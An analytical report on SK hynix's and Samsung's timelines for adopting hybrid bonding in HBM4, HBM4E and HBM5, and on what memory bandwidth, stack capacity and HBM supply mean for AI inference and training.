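In July 2024, SK hynix was still considering both MR-MUF and hybrid bonding for 16-high HBM4, and told investors that hybrid bonding needed further development and testing in complete systems with customers, according to Asia Business Daily. The company then kept hybrid bonding as a backup to MR-MUF.

In March 2026 SK hynix placed its first order for hybrid bonding equipment meant for mass production. The system cost about 20 billion won, or $15 million, and combines Applied Materials' polishing and plasma tools with Besi's bonder, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Completes 12-High Hybrid Bonding HBM Validation* (2026), which relays reports by the Korean outlet The Elec. One system is enough to develop a process and perhaps start a small line, but ordering it does not commit the company to switching to hybrid bonding.

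By late April, SK hynix had validated a 12-high stack made with hybrid bonding. Kim Jong-hoon, a technical leader at the company (not the Kim who later set the yield conditions), announced this at a packaging conference in Seoul. Kim said that preparations were much further along than before and that the company was working to raise yield for mass production, but added, "We cannot disclose specific yield figures," according to Wccftech. The validation is progress because it shows that a full 12-die stack can work. Without a yield figure, though, SK hynix could have anything from a few good samples to a process that is nearly ready for mass production.

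SK hynix had also asked other suppliers, the Korean firms Hanmi Semiconductor and Hanwha Semitech, to develop hybrid bonding technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Launch HBM5 in 2029... Full-Scale Adoption of Hybrid Bonding*. By July, Hanwha Semitech's bonder was under evaluation on an SK hynix production line, according to Yu's *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race* (2026).

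권 (2026) reported in *삼성·SK하이닉스, 美 핫칩스서 차세대 HBM 기술 맞대결* that SK hynix was still considering both methods for HBM4E stacks of 16 layers or more on August 10. On August 23, Lee said at Hot Chips that the company did not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E. Kim Ji-hoon's conditions followed in September. It seems SK hynix is preparing seriously for hybrid bonding but has found no product that needs it soon enough to justify the risk.

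### Samsung's plans and the forecasts

Samsung was more eager than SK hynix to adopt hybrid bonding. In May 2025 it publicly committed to using the technology for HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware, but its HBM4 still uses solder. Samsung has since brought in Besi machines for development and is testing bonders from its subsidiary SEMES, which TrendForce describes as less mature.

Samsung now plans to install its first production equipment at its Pyeongtaek site by the end of 2026, buy about 50 machines from Besi, and reach full production in 2029 or 2030, according to Digital Citizen's *Samsung Reportedly Delays Mass Production of Hybrid Bonding HBM Until 2029*. The article does not name its source, so these details are uncertain. If the number of machines is right, Samsung is planning volume production on a far larger scale than SK hynix's single known order suggests.

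Forecasts made in 2026 disagree about which generation will use hybrid bonding first:

| Reported by | Month | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | April | Mass adoption with HBM5, in 2029–2030 |
| TrendForce | April | 16-high HBM4, from late 2026 or 2027 |
| TrendForce | July | 16-high HBM4E at the earliest |
| Tom's Hardware | August | HBM5 at the earliest, for SK hynix |
| Chiang | August | Possibly later than HBM5 |
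| 헤럴드경제 | September | 16-high HBM4E or 20-high HBM5 |

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing first use with mass adoption, which could be a year or more apart. Lee's statement carries more weight than the industry forecasts because it comes from the company that would have to do the work. It rules out hybrid bonding in SK hynix's HBM4E. Samsung or Micron could still use it in a 16-high HBM4E, but Samsung's reported schedule makes large volumes before 2029 unlikely.

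For now, SK hynix seems most likely to adopt hybrid bonding with HBM5, in 2029 or 2030, and a later date is more likely than an earlier one. The company has not yet publicly shown a 20-high hybrid-bonded stack, and a higher JEDEC limit on stack height or good results from iHBM would give it more reason to wait.

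## The product roadmap and what it means for AI compute

SK hynix can use solder to build everything it plans to sell before HBM5, so a delay in moving to hybrid bonding should do little to slow the growth of memory bandwidth over the next few years. A delay would mainly hold back 20-high stacks, which add capacity, and extra capacity helps less than extra bandwidth when a model is producing text. The number of stacks the industry can make and package probably matters more than the height of each one.

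### HBM4, HBM4E and HBM5

In November 2025, SK hynix presented a roadmap with 16-high HBM4 and 8-, 12- and 16-high HBM4E in 2026 to 2028, and HBM5 and HBM5E in 2029 to 2031, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Unveils 2029–2031 Roadmap* (2025). In the table below, "announced" marks SK hynix's own figures and plans, and "forecast" marks estimates for a product that nobody has specified yet.

| | HBM4 | HBM4E | HBM5 |
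|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 (shipped), 16 (announced) | 12 (samples shipped), 8 and 16 (announced) | 20 (forecast) |
| Capacity | 36 GB (shipped), 48 GB (announced) | 48 GB (samples shipped) | 80 GB (forecast) |
| Pin speed | over 10 Gb/s (announced) | up to 16 Gb/s (announced) | not set |
| Bandwidth per stack | 2.5–3 TB/s (announced) | 4 TB/s (announced) | 4–8 TB/s (forecast) |
| Volume production | 2026 (shipped) | 2027 (announced) | 2029–2031 (announced) |

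SK hynix's HBM4 is faster than the 2 TB/s in the standard. Mujtaba (2026), in *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*, reports that HBM4E's 16 Gb/s is a 37% improvement on HBM4, which implies that the company's HBM4 runs at about 11.7 Gb/s per connection, or 3 TB/s per stack. HBM4E is therefore about twice as fast as the HBM4 standard, but only a little over a third faster than the HBM4 that SK hynix already sells.

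Trouble synchronizing HBM4's interface delayed SK hynix's mass production to the third quarter of 2026, and the company moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). On its October 28 earnings call, SK hynix described HBM4 yields as quite stable. It expected HBM4 to pass HBM3E in both shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter.

SK hynix made the June samples of HBM4E with 4 GB dies and MR-MUF. The company said their power efficiency was more than 20% higher than the previous generation's. Thermal resistance is about 17% lower than in HBM4, according to 정 (2026) in *삼성 이어 SK도 HBM4E 샘플 공급…메모리 주도권 경쟁 점화*. SK hynix is preparing for full-scale production in 2027, 권 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, SEDEX서 차세대 HBM 격돌…AI칩·소부장도 총출동*. The industry expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to be the first big user, though Nvidia may settle for less memory than it planned.

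HBM5 has no fixed specification, and JEDEC does not appear to have published a standard for it. Samsung said in September that the goal was twice the performance of HBM4E and 20% more performance per watt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E*. The article infers that HBM5 may double the number of connections to 4,096, and it expects about 4 TB/s per stack. But SK hynix's HBM4E already reaches 4 TB/s, so the article was probably doubling the 2 TB/s of the HBM4 standard. Doubling SK hynix's figure would give

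4,096 × 16 ÷ 8 = 8,192 GB/s, or about 8 TB/s

Samsung's two goals also imply a hotter stack. Twice the performance at 1.2 times the performance per watt takes about 1.7 times the power.

Although HBM5 has no standard yet, SK hynix has begun testing it, presumably with an early test version. In September, TSMC gave the company a partner award for their joint work validating HBM5 on CoWoS, according to 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, TSMC 기술 행사서 차세대 AI 메모리 공개*. CoWoS is TSMC's process for putting a processor and its memory stacks on one interposer. The award suggests that SK hynix plans to sell HBM5 between 2029 and 2031, but according to TrendForce's summary of the roadmap, the company will only start developing it then.

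### The partnerships with TSMC and Nvidia

SK hynix depends on TSMC to make the HBM4 base die and to package the finished stacks with the processor. TrendForce describes a three-way arrangement in which SK hynix matches its HBM supply to Nvidia's orders and TSMC does the packaging.

NVIDIA (2026) announced that SK Group, the conglomerate that includes SK hynix, signed letters of intent with Nvidia in July 2026 for a partnership worth more than $500 billion, much of it for data centers. Under the memory part, Nvidia would secure a long-term supply and the two companies would develop future HBM together. Letters of intent usually leave the binding terms for later, and the announcement gives no volumes or prices for memory.

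Nvidia is also taking over part of the design. In August it presented NVHBM, which moves the memory controller from the processor into the stack and uses a base die designed for Nvidia's products, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계*. Nvidia plans to develop it with the major memory makers, so SK hynix could end up supplying memory dies for the same base die as its rivals. The quality and cost of stacking would then matter more, because the products would differ less in other ways.

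### Why bandwidth limits text generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one the processor reads the model's active weights, the ones that it uses in that step. Many models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. The memory sets a ceiling on speed:

steps per second = total bandwidth ÷ data read per step

Suppose that a model has 100 GB of active weights and runs on an accelerator with eight stacks. At the speed of the HBM4 standard, the ceiling is

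8 × 2,048 ÷ 100 ≈ 164 steps per second

The figure is 328 with HBM4E and about 240 with the HBM4 that SK hynix actually makes. Real systems are slower because they also spend time computing and passing data between chips.

One user getting 328 tokens a second would be a very expensive use of an accelerator. Operators instead serve many users in a batch. The processor reads the weights once and uses them to work out the next token for everyone, so the cost of reading the weights is spread across the batch. (The saving is smaller for models that use different weights for different tokens, because a large batch needs most of them.)

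Even with batching, each user needs a separate KV cache, the record of the conversation so far that lets the model avoid reprocessing it at every step. This cache grows with every token. SK hynix estimates that 1,000 AI agents, each with a context of about 32,000 tokens, need 10.5 TB of KV cache (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스, '계산하는 HBM' 꺼냈다…AI 추론 성능 최대 5.15배*). That is about half the HBM in Nvidia's 72-accelerator Vera Rubin NVL72 system.

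It comes to 10.5 GB per agent, so with the same 100 GB of weights

data read per step = 100 GB + 10.5 GB × number of agents

Eight 48 GB stacks of HBM4E hold 384 GB, which leaves room for 27 agents. A single agent running alone would get up to 297 tokens a second. With 27 running, each gets about 85, for a total of about 2,300 tokens a second, and the KV cache makes up about three-quarters of the data the processor reads.

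### What taller stacks add

A 20-high stack of 4 GB dies would hold 80 GB, compared with 48 GB for a 12-high one. But at 4 TB/s, reading the whole stack would take 20 milliseconds instead of 12.

The same example shows how much this matters. Each row below has eight stacks at 4 TB/s, filled with as many agents as fit:

| Stack | Total capacity (GB) | Agents | Tokens/s per agent | Tokens/s in total |
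|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-high | 384 | 27 | 85 | 2,300 |
| 16-high | 512 | 39 | 64 | 2,500 |
| 20-high | 640 | 51 | 52 | 2,600 |

Going from 16 to 20 layers per stack adds enough memory for 12 more agents but raises total output by only about 5%. Doubling the bandwidth of the 12-high stacks would double the system's output with those stacks, to about 4,600 tokens a second.

The example understates the value of tall stacks in some ways. While an agent waits for a web page to load, its KV cache still has to be stored, but the processor does not have to read it until the agent resumes. Extra capacity also lets a large model fit on fewer accelerators. And if the weights nearly filled the shorter stacks, a few more gigabytes would increase the batch size far more than in the example. Still, an operator choosing between faster and taller stacks would usually want the faster ones.

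### Whether memory is falling behind

Memory makers argue that bandwidth is the bottleneck for AI. In a speech that SK hynix published, its development chief, Ahn Hyun, called this "memory wall" the most critical obstacle to AI's progress. *마이크론 "AI 성능 병목은 메모리⋯연산 속도 못 따라가는 HBM* (황, 2026) reports that a Micron engineer said at Hot Chips in August that AI compute triples every two years while HBM bandwidth less than doubles. At those rates, the ratio of compute to bandwidth grows by at least half every two years.

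The gap between compute and memory bandwidth is old and well documented, though both companies sell memory and so have an interest in stressing it. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami et al., 2024) found that over 20 years the peak compute of server hardware grew by a factor of 3.0 every two years, while DRAM bandwidth grew by a factor of only 1.6.

HBM bandwidth has lately grown faster than that. Bandwidth per stack rises from about 1 TB/s with HBM3E, whose 12-high version entered mass production in 2024, to a promised 4 TB/s with HBM4E in 2027. That is roughly 2.5 times every two years, if accelerators run the new stacks at full speed. Makers also fit more stacks around each processor. Tom's Hardware cites a TSMC forecast of 20 to 24 per package by the end of the decade, which would raise total bandwidth even if each stack got no faster.

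The growth of inference, the running of finished models, is also hard to reconcile with a worsening memory wall. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If memory had increasingly limited inference, one would expect inference capacity to have grown more slowly than computing capacity. Faster memory in newer accelerators and better software may both be part of the reason it didn't, so the figures do not show that bandwidth is unimportant.

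### Alternatives to taller stacks

Some of the data now held in HBM could go elsewhere. Operators already move idle KV caches to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives, as Patel and colleagues describe. High-bandwidth flash (HBF) would add a level in between. It stacks flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, much as HBM stacks DRAM. SK hynix and Sandisk released the first HBF specification in August. It allows up to 512 GB and 3 TB/s (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix, Sandisk release first HBF specs with up to 512GB*).

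That is more than six times the capacity of a 20-high HBM stack, at three-quarters of HBM4E's bandwidth. 권 (2026) reports in *SK하닉 'HBM' 보는 삼성 사장…에이직랜드의 TSMC 발언도 경청* that Ahn has said HBF could hold the KV cache that does not fit in HBM. But rewriting wears out flash, and an active KV cache grows with every token. HBF looks better suited to data that a model reads often and seldom changes, such as its weights or a long document that many users ask about. SK hynix's roadmap puts HBF products in 2029 to 2031, alongside HBM5, so they could reduce the need for 20-high stacks just when those stacks are due.

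Stacking memory directly on the processor would improve bandwidth and power use more. SK hynix estimates that moving a bit between a processor and the HBM beside it takes 2 to 3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and that stacking could cut this to 0.2 or 0.3. For eight HBM4E stacks at full speed, that would reduce the power used to move data from roughly 520 to 790 watts to roughly 52 to 79 watts. Samsung is aiming for four to eight times the performance per processor of HBM4E with its version, zHBM.

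These designs have their own heat problem, because the memory sits on top of the hottest chip in the package. They may still need hybrid bonding. According to 권, Samsung uses it in 3D Cube-H, its process for connecting chips vertically. If SK hynix uses copper joints to attach memory to a processor, its work on hybrid bonding will still be useful even if HBM stacks never get past 16 layers.

A custom base die is the alternative closest to production, and its benefits don't depend on how the memory dies above it are joined. Nvidia and SK hynix both plan to move the memory controller into the base die, which frees space on the processor for more computing. SK hynix also wants to do some computing in the base die, so that less data has to travel to the processor. It claims this would give up to 5.15 times the inference performance, but that is a best-case figure from the company selling the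 product, and software would have to change to use the feature.

### Supply and software

The most immediate limit on AI compute is the supply of HBM stacks. In June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed an HBM4E wafer with the words "Please make more." In July, SK hynix's chief executive said that the memory shortage would be even worse in 2027 and that demand would exceed supply beyond 2030, according to *What Comes After HBM* (Morehead, 2026).

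Packaging capacity is also short. TrendForce reports that TSMC's CoWoS capacity should reach 115,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and about 170,000 in 2027, an increase of 21% to 48%. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. For that growth to continue, most of it will have to come from getting more computing power out of each wafer that TSMC packages.

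In a shortage, switching to hybrid bonding too early could do more harm than switching too late. If the new process yielded 70% and the old one 90%, SK hynix would get 22% fewer working stacks from the same number of attempts. In the example above, no plausible gain from four extra layers would make up for that loss.

Software can also make up for lower bandwidth. If engineers store each weight in 4 bits instead of 8, the 100 GB model shrinks to 50 GB, and standard HBM4 can run 328 steps a second, the same as HBM4E with the 8-bit version. This requires no new memory, though the smaller model may be a little less accurate.

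Algorithms matter even more for how capable models become. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, a far larger improvement than any generation of HBM has brought.

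But hardware still matters as algorithms improve. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It is also hard to infer the cost of serving a model to millions of people from a statement about capabilities, and serving is where memory bandwidth matters most.

### What a late switch would slow

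Pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, would benefit little from faster memory. The model processes large amounts of text at once, so the processor does a lot of computing with each weight it reads. Patel and colleagues describe training as limited more often by compute than by bandwidth. In reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its results, the model has to generate long answers for the trainers to score. That work resembles inference and benefits from faster memory in the same way. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training, the distinction between training and inference matters less.

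Reliable memory is especially important for training. Micron, citing Meta's Llama 3 paper, attributed 17% of unplanned training interruptions to HBM problems. One bad stack can stop a job running on thousands of accelerators. If hybrid-bonded joints failed slightly more often than solder, the lost training time could outweigh the benefits of cooler or taller memory, so SK hynix has good reason to insist on a proven lifetime before it switches.

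A delay to hybrid bonding would not affect HBM4 or HBM4E, since MR-MUF covers both up to 16 layers. It might not stop HBM5 from doubling bandwidth either, because solder should still fit twice as many connections between dies. The 20-high stack would probably be late, but SK hynix could sell a 16-high HBM5 stack in its place, with 64 GB instead of 80 GB. For inference, the smaller capacity would most affect agents with long contexts, and operators would have to use more accelerators or move more of the KV cache out of HBM. If JEDEC raises the height limit far enough, SK hynix might avoid this loss of capacity.

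If HBM5 does need 1.7 times the power of HBM4E, SK hynix may not be able to cool a soldered stack at full speed, even with iHBM. It would then have to run the memory slower until hybrid bonding was ready, and the delay would reduce bandwidth as well as capacity.
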